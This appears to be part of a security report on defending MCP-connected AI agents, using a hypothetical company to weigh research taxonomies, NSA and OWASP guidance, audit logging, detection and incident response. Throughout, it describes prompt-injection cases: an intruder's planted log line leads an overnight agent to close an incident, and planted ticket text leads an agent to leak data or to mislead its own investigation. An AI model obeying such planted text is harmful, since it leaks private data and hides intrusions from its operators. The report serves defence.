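Krakauer and Schaad compared these grades with what happened on a company's file-transfer server. The server's sign-in checks rejected expired tokens, as predicted. The developers tried wrapping outside content in markers showing its source, but this failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such markers. They left out masking of sensitive fields because it would have made the product less useful, and they left gateway controls to customers.

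This is one case, and the researchers took part in the work they judged. They say anyone who applies the four questions will reach the same grades, but they report no test of this with other people.

The study's bigger limitation is that it leaves out the application and the client. FIDES, which works in the application, blocked planted instructions on AgentDojo without any change to MCP. The failed markers might have worked with an application designed to read them. The maintainers could still help by defining one format for such labels, since Pellworth's assistant receives text from four vendors. But a label in the protocol wouldn't fully repair the weakness, because the model would still read the labelled text.

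### Which attacks existing defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) sorts 49 attacks into six layers, including the application and the client, by the earliest point at which someone could block each attack. It also names a fallback layer. For example, a public directory can inspect a tool when its developer submits it, but the application has to catch the change if the developer makes the tool malicious later.

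They then judged which of the attacks each of 13 defences could address. The defences included commercial products and research prototypes.

| Layer | Attacks | Highest share covered by one defence | Defences that cover none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 9 | 44% | 5 |
| Application | 13 | 38% | 3 |
| MCP client | 11 | 36% | 5 |
| MCP server | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% | 10 |
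| Directories and software supply | 6 | 100% | 4 |

The gap in the network layer that Rostamzadeh and colleagues stress is probably less serious than it looks. Ten of the 13 defences cover none of its attacks, but the layer contains only four, and ordinary web encryption already addresses one of them, message interception. They also describe the software supply as poorly defended, although one defence in their table covers all six attacks there.

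The application and client layers matter more for Pellworth. Together they account for 24 of the 49 attacks, and no single defence covers even 40% of the attacks in either layer. The agent's supplier controls both, so Pellworth can add outside checks but can't rewrite the software.

The percentages show the share of attacks that a defence could plausibly address. The researchers didn't test whether the defence would succeed, so actual protection is likely to be lower. For example, a scanner that reads tool descriptions before the assistant starts can't inspect a ticket that arrives later.

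### The NSA's guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and also advises on protecting government and defence networks. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, asks organisations to:

- keep an inventory of their agents and tools, and scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers
- choose servers that someone still maintains
- run tools in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible
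- send outbound traffic through a filter
- treat each tool's output as untrusted when another tool or agent receives it
- sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time
- log every tool call, with its exact arguments and the identities involved

The request for signatures goes well beyond the specification, which relies on an encrypted connection. A signature with an expiry time would let the recipient detect a message that someone had altered or resent later. But the vendor and the agent's supplier would both have to support it, so Pellworth couldn't add it to a hosted connection on its own. A signature also wouldn't expose text planted in a genuine record.

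The NSA also warns that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a call is harmless. The July revision makes this more pressing because a client that loses its connection before the reply arrives must send the call again with a new request number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If Pellworth's assistant lost its connection just after publishing a status notice, the server might publish the notice again, because the new number makes the repeat look like a separate request. The vendor can prevent this by checking for duplicates.

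Some of the NSA's criticisms are out of date because they address the November 2025 revision. For instance, the NSA objected that servers could send requests to clients, and the July revision replaced that arrangement. But the NSA pointed out that the core specification sets no rules for renewing or revoking tokens, and the July list of changes adds none on revocation.

The NSA advises organisations to prefer a local MCP server for private data. This would help Pellworth only a little, because the incident text would still go to the AI company.

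### What a log must record

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and why. At Pellworth, such a log would show that the overnight agent closed an incident because an intruder had written in a log line that the failed logins were a planned test.

| What to record | Entry in this example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User | None, since the agent was working unattended | The vendor |
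| Agent | The overnight agent | The vendor and the agent's supplier |
| Token | A fingerprint that identifies the token but can't replace it | The vendor |
| Tool and arguments | "Update incident", with the incident's number and the status "closed" | The vendor |
| Result | The change succeeded | The vendor |
| Text the model had read | The line about a planned test | The agent's supplier |
| Source of that text | A visitor's web request | The system that first received it |
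| Approval | None | The agent's supplier |

OWASP's *MCP08:2025* recommends logging the time, agent, session, tool, arguments, a summary of the response and, where relevant, the user. The NSA adds a hash of the result where feasible. An investigator can use the hash to check that a saved copy is unchanged, but can't recover the text from it. OWASP also recommends saving snapshots of the model's context. Neither list has a separate field for the token or for the author of the text the model read. An author field would show that the intruder's line came from a stranger.

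No single company has the whole record. The incident tool's vendor can show that the agent closed the incident, but the reason is in the conversation that the AI company stores, so Pellworth has to match the two records. OWASP's session identifier won't help on a server that follows the July revision, which removed protocol sessions. The revision's trace labels can link the records instead, if every supplier passes them on and keeps them. Clients also state their own name in each call, so an investigator should identify the agent from the verified token.

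The logs need protection too. OWASP recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, and approval from two people before anyone deletes a log. It also recommends masking personal details, which conflicts with the NSA's request for exact arguments. Pellworth could encrypt the exact arguments and let only its investigators read them.

The maintainers are unlikely to settle these questions soon. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies were encountering, and said it expected most work on such problems to become optional extensions. The August roadmap doesn't include audit trails in its five priorities. The version updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no audit work among its planned results either, and its target for the next release is 30 March 2027. Pellworth should therefore put the fields it needs in its contracts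 with suppliers.

### Why an attack can look like normal work

A security product that looks for stolen passwords, malicious files or forbidden connections will not detect an attack that uses planted text, because the text leads the assistant to make permitted calls with a valid token.

Since July, a gateway has been able to allow or block a call based on the tool name in its header. This check can't distinguish adding a note from closing an incident if the same "update incident" tool does both. The vendor can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers, so the gateway could detect a change to "closed".

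Sequences of calls reveal more than single calls. Pellworth could raise an alert whenever an agent reads a customer's ticket, opens a private incident and then replies to that customer in the same conversation. To do so, it has to collect the calls to the support desk and the incident tool in one place. OWASP also suggests recording an agent's normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. This works better for the overnight agent, which does much the same work every night, than for an engineer's assistant, whose investigations vary.

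Suppliers can detect some attacks that a customer can't. If an attacker sends the same false error report to thousands of companies, Pellworth sees only one plausible report, while the error tracker's vendor can see all of them. The AI company might notice the same planted text in many customers' conversations, if its contracts allow it to look.

### Revoking access and tracing copies

After a leak, Pellworth would have to act in several places:

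1. Suspend the assistant, delete any shared keys, and revoke its access and refresh tokens for all four systems.
2. Save the conversations and the logs before a supplier's storage period ends or an attacker deletes them.
3. Cancel exports and other background jobs, and look for changes that outlast the tokens, such as new routing rules, accounts or instructions in the agent's memory.
4. Replace every password and key in the records that the agent read.
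5. List the places the data may have reached, and ask each company to delete its copies.

Revoking a refresh token stops the client from getting new access tokens, but an existing access token may work until it expires. An hour could be too long, since the attacker who used Drift's credential exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The vendor should offer a way to block an access token immediately. Background jobs need separate attention because they can keep running after the call that started them ends. Akamai, which sells network security, warns that attackers could abuse the long-running tasks that MCP now supports.

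The maintainers are working on Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a protection against stolen tokens. The client must prove on each call that it holds a private key linked to the token. A thief with only the token couldn't use it, but one who broke into the AI company might steal the key too.

Pellworth can use logs to work out the minimum and maximum amount of data that could have leaked. Suppose the assistant fetched 30 incidents during the affected conversation, and its reply to the attacker contained details from two. Pellworth knows that those two leaked, and it should treat the other 28 as exposed until it has checked every message, web address, image and domain-name lookup that could have carried them out. Searching for exact sentences isn't enough, because the model may have paraphrased.

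Pellworth can ask honest companies to delete their copies of leaked data, but not the attacker. Changing a leaked password makes every copy useless. Details of a patient's medical condition or a complaint about a colleague can't be made useless in the same way, so Pellworth may have to warn the people concerned. It also needs suppliers to report breaches quickly. Cloudflare, for example, heard about the Drift theft three days after Salesloft had cut off Drift's access to Salesforce.

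### Investigating an agent with the same agent

An engineer who finds a wrongly closed incident will probably ask the assistant what happened, as she does every morning. To answer, the assistant has to reread the intruder's line, and it may again treat the failed logins as a planned test. If the intruder has altered the assistant's memory or settings, those changes will carry over into a new conversation. The assistant may also still have the credentials it misused, so the investigation could cause a second leak.

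The incident tool creates a similar problem. Staff would normally open a new incident and record their findings there, where the assistant can read them. Planted text could then make the assistant send the attacker a summary of what Pellworth knows, or close the new incident too.

Pellworth should suspend the assistant before asking any questions, and keep the investigation somewhere the assistant has never had access to. Investigators should get the record of the assistant's calls directly from the vendors. If the logs have gaps, investigators can rebuild part of the timeline from firewall and proxy records, as OWASP recommends. They can then compare the assistant's earlier account with the calls it made.

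A second AI agent could help search thousands of log entries, working from read-only copies with no network connection or access to live systems. A different model would not carry over the altered memory or the old credentials, but the planted line would still be in the evidence and could mislead the new model too. A person should therefore read the original entries behind any finding that an event was harmless.
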